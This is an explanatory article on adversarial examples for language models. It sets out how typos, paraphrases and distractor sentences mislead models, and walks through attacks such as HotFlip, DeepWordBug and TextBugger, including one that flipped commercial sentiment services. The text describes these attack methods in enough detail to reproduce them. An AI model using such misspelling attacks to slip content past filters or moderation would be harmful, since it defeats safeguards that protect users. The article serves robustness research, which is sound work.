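# Typos and syntactic paraphrase as attacks on language models, and how they differ from questions that are hard because of their content

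## What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a competent person would get it right. Much of the early work dealt with image recognition. Researchers then carried the idea over to text, where the models in question are now mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to continue a text and so to answer questions. Such a model can fail on a question because of how it is written or because of what it asks. One question in four versions shows the difference:

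- Clean: "Which American president delivered the Gettysburg Address?"
- With typos: "Which Amercian president deliverd the Gettysburg Adress?"
- With its sentence structure rewritten: "The Gettysburg Address was delivered by which American president?"
- Replaced by another question: "Which American president's memorial was the site of the 'I Have a Dream' speech?"

The answer to all four versions is Abraham Lincoln. The memorial question adapts a clue from *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), for which trivia enthusiasts wrote quiz questions to defeat a computer. A strong current model would very likely answer all four versions correctly, so they illustrate kinds of change but don't show how hard each one is.

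The surface form of a text is the characters, words and sentence structure that express it. Its content is what it says or asks, including the facts and reasoning steps a reader needs to reach the answer. The three Gettysburg versions differ only in surface form, so anyone who knows who gave the speech can answer all of them. The memorial question differs in content, because a reader has to work out where Martin Luther King Jr. gave the "I Have a Dream" speech and then whom that place honours. This difficulty is content-based, meaning that it remains however the question is worded. Brittleness is a model's tendency to go from right to wrong when only the surface form changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* to describe models that make mistakes when the input contains keyboard typos.

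### The definition

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an original input, $x'$ a changed version of it, and $y(x)$ the correct answer to $x$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $f$ when three conditions hold:

1. $y(x') = y(x)$: the correct answer has not changed.
2. $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$: the distance $d$ between the two inputs stays within some small limit $\varepsilon$.
3. $f(x') \ne y(x')$: the model gets the changed input wrong.

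Researchers usually also require that the model got the original right, since otherwise the change didn't cause the error. The change is called a perturbation, and an attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that makes the model err.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as modified samples that resemble the original, for instance by some distance metric, but change the model's prediction. This description does not require the correct answer to stay the same, which matters for text because a model should change its prediction when the correct answer changes.

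Other definitions leave out closeness. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), for example, defines adversarial examples as inputs maliciously designed to make a model perform poorly. The memorial question keeps the answer "Abraham Lincoln", and a model may well get it wrong, but no small change to the Gettysburg question would produce it. It is therefore not an adversarial example of that question under the three conditions, though it can be one under the broad definition in the opening sentence above. In place of closeness, the broad definition needs evidence that competent people do answer the question correctly.

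The memorial question also shows that condition 1 is weaker than it looks. A change preserves meaning only if it leaves both the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. Replacing the Gettysburg question with the memorial question keeps the answer but changes the information needed to reach it.

### Why closeness is harder to define for text

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An attacker can change every number by a step or two of brightness and measure the distance between the original and altered images as the largest change, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$. If the limit $\varepsilon$ on this distance is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Condition 1 is then met automatically, because people would name the same object in both.

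The smallest possible change to a sentence is to a single character, and a reader can usually see even that. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. This is very nearly true. The exceptions are encoding tricks, such as replacing the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same on screen but has a different code. Ordinary typos and rewordings are visible, so invisibility cannot be the test of whether they count as adversarial examples.

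Spelling changes are usually measured by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. In the typo version of the Gettysburg question, "deliverd" and "Adress" are each missing one letter, which makes two edits. "Amercian" has two neighbouring letters swapped, which adds two more for a total of four. Some variants of the measure count a swap as one edit.

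Four edits are also enough to turn "summer" into "winter". Morris and colleagues make this change to a line of Shakespeare as an example of a perturbation that does not preserve meaning. The poet then asks whether to compare the beloved to a winter's day. A harmless set of typos and a reversal of meaning can therefore have the same edit distance. A large edit distance doesn't always indicate a change in meaning either. The restructured version of the Gettysburg question is more than thirty edits from the clean one, although it asks the same thing.

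Morris and colleagues therefore divide closeness into four constraints, and an attacker chooses the ones that suit the purpose. The perturbed text may have to keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original at the character level (as measured by edit distance, for example), or look unaltered to a reader. An attacker who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, but one who passes a forbidden document to willing readers need not care whether it looks altered.

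A rewording can preserve a text's meaning and still change the correct answer. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Human judges have to decide whether an attack's rewordings preserve meaning, and the answer is often disputed.

### What the attacker knows and how hard the attacker looks

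A white-box attack uses the model's internal values, most usefully the gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would grow if one part of the input changed slightly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they have to submit a changed text to learn its effect. The Gettysburg question has 51 letters, and replacing any one of them with any of the 25 others gives 1,275 variants. A black-box attacker may have to try these one at a time. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an attacker with the gradient can estimate the most damaging replacement from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

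NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks assume far more access, and researchers run them mainly to learn how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

How the attacker chooses the perturbation matters as much as access. Random perturbation imitates accidental typos by replacing letters with neighbouring keys or swapping two letters, at a fixed rate and in random positions. Worst-case perturbation searches within a budget, such as a maximum number of edits, for the change that does the most harm. If only one of those 1,275 variants misleads a model, a random typo will mislead it less than once in a thousand tries, while a worst-case attacker who checks every variant will succeed every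 time. Both results are correct, but the first estimates how often careless typists will encounter the error, and the second shows what a determined attacker can achieve.

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) separates people's unintentional misspellings from their intentional ones, which include words they disguise to get past spam filters and content moderation.

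The standard score for a worst-case attack is accuracy under attack. For $n$ questions, with $B(x_i)$ as the set of perturbations that the budget allows for question $x_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y(x_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model answers correctly under every allowed perturbation of the question and 0 if any perturbation makes it answer incorrectly. For random noise, an average over $B(x_i)$ replaces the minimum. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an attack then makes it answer 30 of those 90 incorrectly, accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack's success rate, which counts only the questions the model originally answered correctly, is 33%.

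No real attack tries everything in $B(x_i)$, so the measured figure can only overstate the model's robustness. The figure also depends on how strictly the attacker enforced the constraints. A loose constraint on preserving meaning allows more perturbations and produces more apparent successes, including some where the perturbation changed the question's right answer.

An adversarial example transfers when it defeats a model other than the one it was made to defeat. An attacker can therefore use white-box methods to build an example on a model whose parameters are public, then send it to one whose parameters are secret. Transfer also gives researchers a clue to why an example works, since an input that defeats a single model may exploit a quirk of that model, while one that defeats many suggests a weakness they share. Transfer does not always work in both directions. Wallace and colleagues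 found that questions written against a text-search system also fooled neural networks, but not the reverse.

### How a tokeniser turns a small change into a large one

Edit distance measures a typo by the letters changed, but most language models do not process text letter by letter. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses each token's number to look up a list of values that represents it. Strings that were frequent in the tokeniser's training text get their own token, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. A typo turns a common word into a rare string, which is then usually split. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists what different tokenisers do with "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro". OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4o has a single token for "doctor" but cuts "doctro" into "doct"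 and "ro", while Meta's for Llama 3.2 cuts it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Although only two letters have been swapped, the model receives two or three fragments that rarely appeared together in its training text instead of the token for "doctor". Sometimes a fragment is itself an unrelated word, as when "youneg", a typo for "young", becomes "you" and "neg" in an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025). The damage does not always last, since models can often reassemble the intended word internally, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) show in *From Tokens to Words*.

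Unlike a typo, rewriting the sentence structure leaves "Gettysburg", "delivered" and "president" whole, so the model receives familiar tokens in a different order. Both perturbations preserve the content, but they change the model's input in different ways, so a defence against one, such as a spelling corrector, does not work against the other.

### The main families of perturbation

Surveys commonly sort attacks on text by the unit that changes, be it the character, the word or the sentence. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, from 2023, does so too. Applied to the Gettysburg question, the main families look like this:

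| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level noise | Single characters, by swapping, dropping, adding or replacing them | "Which Amercian president deliverd the Gettysburg Adress?" |
| Word substitution (lexical paraphrase) | Words, while the structure largely stays | "Which US president gave the Gettysburg Address?" |
| Syntactic paraphrase | The sentence structure | "The Gettysburg Address was delivered by which American president?" |
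| Added distractor sentences | The passage that comes with the question | An extra sentence: "Governor Hale delivered the Harrisburg Address." |

Character-level noise and syntactic paraphrase relax different constraints among those that Morris and colleagues set out. Typos break correct spelling but stay within a few edits of the original, while a paraphrase keeps the language correct but can differ from the original by any number of edits. Word substitution is meant to satisfy every constraint at once, with the particular risk that a near-synonym can shift the meaning. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes its meaning, so the model should change its verdict.

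Distractor sentences fit the scheme less neatly. Jia and Liang (2017) introduced them in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, for tests in which a model answers questions about a paragraph. Their program inserts a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't change the correct answer. The question keeps its wording, and the model makes a different kind of mistake. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) distinguishes oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a change that makes no difference, from overstability, where it misses a difference that matters. A model that fails because of typos is oversensitive. A model that answers "Governor Hale" because it misses the difference between Harrisburg and Gettysburg is overstable, and its failure is already partly about content.

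The memorial question has no row in the table because it is a new question, not a perturbation of the old one. Wallace and colleagues made this distinction in the 2019 version of their paper. They classed character noise and syntax changes together as surface-level "breaks" and said that their own questions were difficult because of their semantic content. The distinction is less clear in practice, since many of their questions also reword familiar clues. A model that fails on one of those may have failed because of the wording, the content or both.

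## Character-level noise: how typos are made into attacks

Misspelled text reaches a language model in three ways. People make natural errors when they mistype or don't know a spelling. Researchers produce synthetic noise with a program that damages clean text by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters in every word. In a chosen attack, someone searches for the misspellings that most harm one particular model's performance. Any of the three can turn "American" into "Amercian", so readers can't tell from the misspelling alone how it was produced. The three differ in how the misspellings are selected, and a model that handles one kind well may do badly on another.

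Natural errors are the hardest to test, because the tester needs faulty text with a known correct answer. Researchers therefore often collect lists of real misspellings and insert them into clean test sentences. Sperduti and Moreo call these misspellings hybrid, since a person made the error but a program inserted it into the sentence. People also misspell words on purpose to get them past content filters.

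### Early evidence from machine translation

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three translation systems trained on clean text. The char2char system read its input letter by letter, while Nematus read pieces of words, much as today's language models do. The charCNN system read whole words but computed each word's representation from its letters. All three translated TED talk transcripts from German and Czech into English, and charCNN also translated from French.

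The researchers damaged the source text in five ways, which they illustrate with the word "noise":

- **Swap:** two neighbouring letters inside the word change places ("nosie"), once in every word of four letters or more.
- **Middle random:** all letters except the first and last change order ("nisoe").
- **Fully random:** all letters change order ("iones").
- **Keyboard:** a neighbouring key replaces one letter in every word ("noide").
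- **Natural:** a recorded human error replaces the word wherever the researchers' lists contain one. The lists came from Wikipedia edits and from texts by language learners.

They scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure of how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human reference, $c$ the length of the machine translation and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

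$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The middle factor penalises translations that are too short. A score of 100 means the translation matches the reference, and a score close to 0 means they share almost no sequences of several words. BLEU undervalues a good translation that uses different words from the reference, but this matters less when the same system translates the same talks with and without noise.

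The scores for German were:

| System | Clean | Swap | Keyboard | Fully random | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

A single letter swap per word cut Nematus's score by nine tenths, and a single wrong key per word cut it almost to zero. char2char was not protected either, even though it reads letter by letter. Shuffling the whole middle of a word was about as harmful as one swap. On French, charCNN scored 9.71 with shuffling and 10.52 with a swap, and on Czech it scored 6.67 with shuffling and 6.56 with a swap.

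Belinkov and Bisk gave a native German speaker a scrambled German version of the well-known internet text claiming that the order of letters inside a word doesn't matter. The speaker had not seen the text before and translated it without trouble, while all three translation systems produced nonsense. This is only one reader and one sentence, but it makes it plausible that this kind of noise meets the condition that a competent person would still get the input right.

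In the table, natural errors look milder than synthetic noise, but they also affected fewer words. Keyboard noise damaged every word, whereas the lists of human errors covered only about 40% of the words in the German test. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether a human error does less harm than a random one. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) that Sperduti and Moreo describe. Volunteers retyped questions without being allowed to correct their typos, and four question-answering models then lost slightly less accuracy on average than they did with synthetic noise.

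Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether a spell-checker would solve the problem. They ran texts with natural errors through Google Translate, both uncorrected and after accepting Google's first spelling suggestion for every detected mistake. For German, the score was 38.7 on clean text, 18.6 with errors and 25.0 after correction, so the spell-checker recovered about a third of the loss. For French, the scores were 43.3, 16.7 and 21.4. Correction made Czech slightly worse, from 12.3 to 11.2. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often offered a long list of candidates whose first entry was not necessarily right. A corrector that considered the whole sentence might have done better.

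These results describe systems from 2017. Peters and Martins (2024) repeated this kind of test in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* and found that recent translation models and large language models were far more robust to many kinds of noise than older models, even when they translated clean text only about as well. None of the open language models they tested used a technique designed to improve robustness.

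### HotFlip: using the gradient to find the worst letter

HotFlip, a white-box attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues on classifiers that read text one character at a time, uses the model's gradient to estimate which letter is worth changing. The noise in the translation experiments did not depend on the model.

Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing the letter $a$ with $b$, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, therefore changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1.

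Let $J$ be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Although the entries can only be 0 or 1 in real text, the model's formulas also accept values in between, so one can calculate how fast $J$ would rise if an entry rose slightly. This rate is the partial derivative of $J$ with respect to that entry, and the gradient is the collection of all these derivatives. For the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, the estimated gain in loss from a flip is the difference of two of them:

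$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The first term is the effect of switching $b$ on. The second has a minus sign because the flip switches $a$ off.

One of the researchers' examples is a news item about the South African township of Soweto, which celebrates its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gives the correct topic, World, a probability of 57%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\ln 0.57 = 0.56$. Suppose that at the position of the "d" in "mood" the derivative is −0.4 for "d", 1.1 for "P" and 0.3 for "k" (these three numbers are invented). The estimated gains are then:

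- "d" to "P": $1.1 - (-0.4) = 1.5$
- "d" to "k": $0.3 - (-0.4) = 0.7$

If no flip elsewhere in the text has a higher estimated loss, HotFlip picks "mooP". The predicted loss is $0.56 + 1.5 = 2.06$, which corresponds to a probability of about 13% for World. This is only an estimate because a derivative describes a tiny step, while a flip is a full step from 0 to 1. To find the real loss, the attacker has to run the model on the changed text. When the researchers did this with "mooP", the classifier was 95% confident that the story was about science and technology.

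HotFlip handles insertions and deletions in the same way. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word by one place, so HotFlip treats it as a flip at that position and every later position in the word. It adds up the estimated gains and divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips, so that changing more entries doesn't inflate the estimate.

One flip is often not enough, and the best single flip may not be part of the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several altered texts at each step. It calculates a new gradient for each text, extends them all by one flip, and keeps the results with the highest sum of estimated gains. The Gettysburg question has 51 letters and 1,275 possible replacements. With a beam of ten texts and a limit of five flips, the search needs 41 gradient calculations, one for the first step and ten for each of the other four. Testing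 every replacement at every step would take about 52,000 runs of the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, a collection of short news items in four topics. They allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters, but only if the altered word was not in the vocabulary, which kept it from turning one real word into another. With a beam of ten, the attack misled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even counting only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed about one character in 24 on average. An attacker who tried random replacements and saw only the model's outputs was much less successful.

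Crowd workers labelled 87.5% of the clean items correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones, so the changes hardly affected human readers. Attacks that replaced whole words succeeded much less often. The researchers adapted HotFlip to replace words in film reviews under strict rules for preserving meaning, but found only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, or 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Few replacement words keep the original meaning, whereas a misspelled word usually remains recognisable.

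HotFlip's calculation does not carry over directly to models that read tokens, because their gradient has no entry for a single letter.

### Attacks that need only the model's output

A black-box attacker can find out which words matter by removing them. If $F_y$ is the model's confidence in its current label $y$ and the text consists of the words $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the importance of the word $w_j$ is

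$$C(w_j) = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m)$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review "The plot was awful" is negative. If removing "awful" lowers its confidence to 40% and removing "plot" lowers it to 94%, the words score 0.55 and 0.01, the sizes of the drops. The attacker then misspells "awful" rather than "plot". Ranking the words of a text this way takes about one query per word.

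*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that ranks words by variations on this idea. One variation replaces the word with a placeholder for unknown words instead of deleting it. Another compares the prediction for the text up to and including the word with the prediction for the text that stops just before it. A third compares the prediction for the text from the word onward with the prediction for the text that starts just after it. DeepWordBug then takes the highest-ranked words and swaps two letters in each, or replaces, deletes or inserts one at random.

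The kind of misspelling made little difference, because the main target model looked up whole words in a fixed dictionary and treated any string not in it as the same unknown word. There are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so nearly any misspelling made the word unknown to the model.

The choice of words made a large difference. Across eight datasets, misspelling random words reduced this model's accuracy by an average of 7% of its original value, while choosing words by the best DeepWordBug score reduced it by 68%. Choosing the words with the largest gradients, which requires access to the model's internal values, reduced it by only 16%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. However, their gradient method used only the size of the gradient at each word, whereas HotFlip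 compares the derivatives for a specific letter and its replacement. A second model, which read individual characters, lost 49% of its accuracy to the attack.

These tests let DeepWordBug make up to 30 edits, which is generous for AG's News, where items average only 41 words. An attacked item could have a typo in almost three quarters of its words. The spam dataset is a fairer test because its emails average 190 words, of which the attack could misspell about 16%. The attack reduced accuracy on that dataset from 96.4% to 25.8%, while the same number of typos in random words reduced it to 67.8%.

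TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), chooses the misspelling as well as the word. In its black-box version it first looks for the sentences that contribute most to the model's verdict, then ranks the words in them by the deletion score above. For each important word it generates five variants:

1. a space inside the word ("f oolish")
2. a missing letter ("folish")
3. two swapped letters ("fooilsh")
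4. a character that looks similar or sits next to the original on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
5. a word with a related meaning ("silly")

TextBugger keeps whichever variant lowers the model's confidence most, then moves to the next word. It stops when the label changes or when an automatic similarity score shows that the text has drifted too far from the original. The fifth variant is a word substitution, so the attack is not purely character-level.

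Li and colleagues tested their attack on ten sentiment-analysis services and models, including ones from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. On film reviews averaging 216 words, its success rate ranged from 66% to 100%. It reached 100% against Amazon's service while altering 1.2% of the words, or two to three per review. Amazon's service rated one review that called a film terrible as negative with 100% confidence. Inserting a space in "weak" and substituting one character in each of "Unfortunately" and "terrible" changed the rating to positive, with 89% confidence.

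Against three models that the researchers had trained themselves, altering a random 10% of the words again rarely worked, succeeding in fewer than 3% of cases. A white-box version of TextBugger succeeded in 80% to 95% while altering no more than about 10% of the words. When the altered film reviews were tried on models they were not made for, between 14.5% and 39.5% still worked, depending on the dataset and the pair of models. Human readers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and noticed only 30% of the planted changes.

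### Random and chosen typos on a current model

These attacks targeted classifiers from 2018 or earlier, but chosen typos still do much more damage than random ones to some current models. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the effects of both on Laya, an open model that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. The task was to identify which of five intentions a short command expressed, such as asking about the weather or playing music. A version fine-tuned for this task classified 97.3% of clean Portuguese commands correctly, and 94.4% when 10% of the words had random typos.

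Brom then searched, one typo at a time, for the typo that most reduced the probability of the model's original decision, much as Pruthi and colleagues had searched for harmful one-character changes in 2019. One chosen typo changed the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, two changed it on 59% and three on 77.5%. In one English example, dropping a letter from "open temperature" to make "open temprature" changed the model's decision from a weather question to a request to play music. Decisions changed even when the model had been highly confident, and the median original probability of those that changed was 0.9999.

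Part of the gap comes from the number of typos. If one word in ten has a typo, many commands of five or six words contain none, whereas the chosen attack altered every command. Three typos are also a lot for so short a text. This version of Laya is also small, with 322 million parameters, so its results illustrate the difference between random and chosen typos but provide little evidence of how easily typos would change the largest language models' answers.

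### Simulating the typos people make

Swapping letters in every word is a poor imitation of human typing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that follows what studies of typing have found about where slips occur. It handles twelve languages, each with its own keyboard layout, and works in four steps:

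1. **Number of typos.** The user sets a rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words. The Gettysburg question has seven words, so it gets one typo at a rate of 10%, three at 40% and five at 70%.
2. **Word.** Longer words attract more typos, so the chance of picking a word is proportional to the square root of its length. "Gettysburg" has a 17% chance of getting the first typo and "the" has 9%. After each typo, MulTypo halves the weight of the word it has just damaged.
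3. **Position.** People rarely get the first letter wrong, so MulTypo never selects it. The weight then rises steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
4. **Type of error.** Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two each have a probability of about 28%, and inserting one has 15%. A replacement or an extra letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the correct one.

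MulTypo also limits swaps to pairs of letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, because swaps typically happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It could produce "Amercian", because the right hand types "i" and the left hand types "c", but not "Amreican", because the left hand types both "e" and "r".

MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words such as "three", because a typo that turned 15 into 16 would change the correct answer to a maths problem. This makes the typos somewhat less realistic, since people do mistype numbers.

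Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's typos look human by showing participants 15 sentences with its errors and 15 with the same four types of error generated without considering keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. In English, they judged the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences and 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic. Sentences with more typos looked less natural, so tests at a rate of 70% are better read as stress tests than as a picture of normal typing.

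The researchers then tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They put typos into the test questions but not into the instructions. The table gives the scores of one model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, in English, German, French and Hindi. The last column gives its scores with noise that isn't based on keyboard layout.

| Task | MulTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 70% | Unconstrained noise, 70% |
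|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| School maths problems | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 24.2 |

The maths scores depend heavily on how the typos are made. At the highest typo rate, the model solved more than three times as many problems with MulTypo's errors as with unconstrained ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training text contained similar ones. Real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history complicate this explanation because, at the same rate, they reduced the maths score to 16.4, nearly as far as the unconstrained typos did. The Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace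 a word with one of a different meaning, so misspelling is not the only cause of that drop.

Across the model families, Zhao and colleagues found maths reasoning the most fragile and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another the most robust. The Qwen models, for instance, hardly changed on those judgements at a typo rate of 10%, but fell from around 40 to around 27 on maths at 70%. Guessing complicates this comparison. A model that guesses gets about 33% right on the sentence task, which has three possible answers, but almost nothing right on maths problems with open answers. The Gemma model in the table scored 22 points above chance on the sentence task at the lowest typo rate and only 10 points above it at the highest, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

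Typos usually hurt larger models less. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. The OLMo family showed a similar trend, but the Qwen models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, from smallest to largest. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not make them more robust to typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt. Accuracy also generally fell as the typo rate rose on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, although there were only 60 problems per language, so each answer is worth almost two points.

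Typos harm some models less in English than averages over many languages suggest. At a typo rate of 10%, the Gemma models scored 2% higher on English than they did without typos, a difference small enough to be chance, but lost about 10% on Bengali and 12% on Russian. The Qwen models lost 5.6% on English and 17.5% on Bengali. Typos in the source text also did less harm when models translated from English than when they translated into English.

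## Why typos still harm language models, and what repairs them

A typo often splits a familiar word into several tokens, but this alone doesn't explain why a model then gets a maths problem wrong. Zhu and colleagues propose that the fragments take up attention the model needs for the evidence in the question, which they call attention diversion.

In each layer of a language model, every token collects information from the tokens before it, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues measured the diversion ratio, the share of this weight that goes to damaged tokens. In one school maths problem, keyboard typos split words into fragments and raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, the fragments received 67% of the attention, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4.

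The main test used Llama 3.1 and three other open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, also from 2024, and Qwen3.5 from 2026. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets:

- BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage
- PIQA: questions about everyday physical tasks
- HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues
- GSM8K: school maths problems

The researchers altered maths problems in three ways. In two versions, they changed one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. In the third, they left the words intact and added fillers such as "um" and "you know". Qwen3.5 solved 84.5% of the clean problems, 84.0% of those with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. The fillers received less than 2.5% of the attention.

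### Testing whether the fragments are to blame

Typos fragment words and make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the same 500 maths problems in five versions, one padded with neutral words to match the length of the versions with typos. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean question.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
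|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Keyboard typos | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

Keyboard typos did more harm than padding of the same length, but only by two points, or ten problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Letter swaps don't fit the explanation, because they fragmented the text as much as keyboard typos did, yet the model scored higher with them than with harmless padding. The losses were also puzzlingly smaller than in the main test. Keyboard typos lowered the score by 5 points here and swaps by 1, while in the main test the same model lost 18 and 28 points on these problems at the same typo rate. The results clearly depend heavily on the exact set-up, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much typos lower scores.

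Zhu and colleagues therefore rely more on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that typos make the answer wrong, $F$ the fragmentation and $\Delta N$ the change in the number of tokens, both measured in standard deviations. The model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2\, \Delta N$$

The estimate for $\beta_1$ was 1.04, so one more standard deviation of fragmentation, at the same length, multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{1.04}$, or about 2.8. This would raise a one-in-three chance of error to about 59%. Extra length without extra fragmentation did not make errors more likely.

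This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of five versions, but the cases mix typo rates from 5% to 30%. A text with more typos has more fragments and also more words that are hard to recognise for other reasons, so some of the apparent effect of fragmentation may come from the additional typos.

The evidence for the second half of the mechanism, diverted attention, is weaker. On its own, an increase of one standard deviation in diverted attention raised the odds of an error by 26%, compared with 93% for fragmentation. Differences in diverted attention between models also don't match differences in how much accuracy they lose. With letter swaps, damaged tokens received 31% of the attention in Qwen3.5 and 10% in Llama 3.1, but the two models lost about the same accuracy, 17 and 16 points on average. This comparison is rough because Qwen3.5 uses ordinary attention in only some of its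 layers.

### Restoring attention and content separately

To find out whether attention does damage of its own, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on a clean maths problem and on the same problem with letter swaps. They then copied parts of the clean run into the damaged one. They could restore the attention pattern, the token content (the list of values that represents each token), or both. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the loss that a repair recovers is

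$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

A negative value means that the repair made things worse.

| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Llama 3.1 lost 34 points to the swaps and another 14 when its attention was restored. Directing a model to the right place doesn't help if the content there is still wrong. Qwen3.5's percentages are very uncertain because it lost only 14 points to the swaps, and with 100 problems per model, the other models' percentages are imprecise too.

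Restoring both parts usually helped, as expected, because it gives the model something close to the clean question. Restoring attention alone did harm, which suggests that diversion is not a separate fault that can be fixed by itself. The researchers also reduced Llama 3.1's attention to unusual tokens, and its maths accuracy fell by up to 31 points. The model apparently needs the fragments to work out what the misspelled word was, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that models can reassemble words internally.

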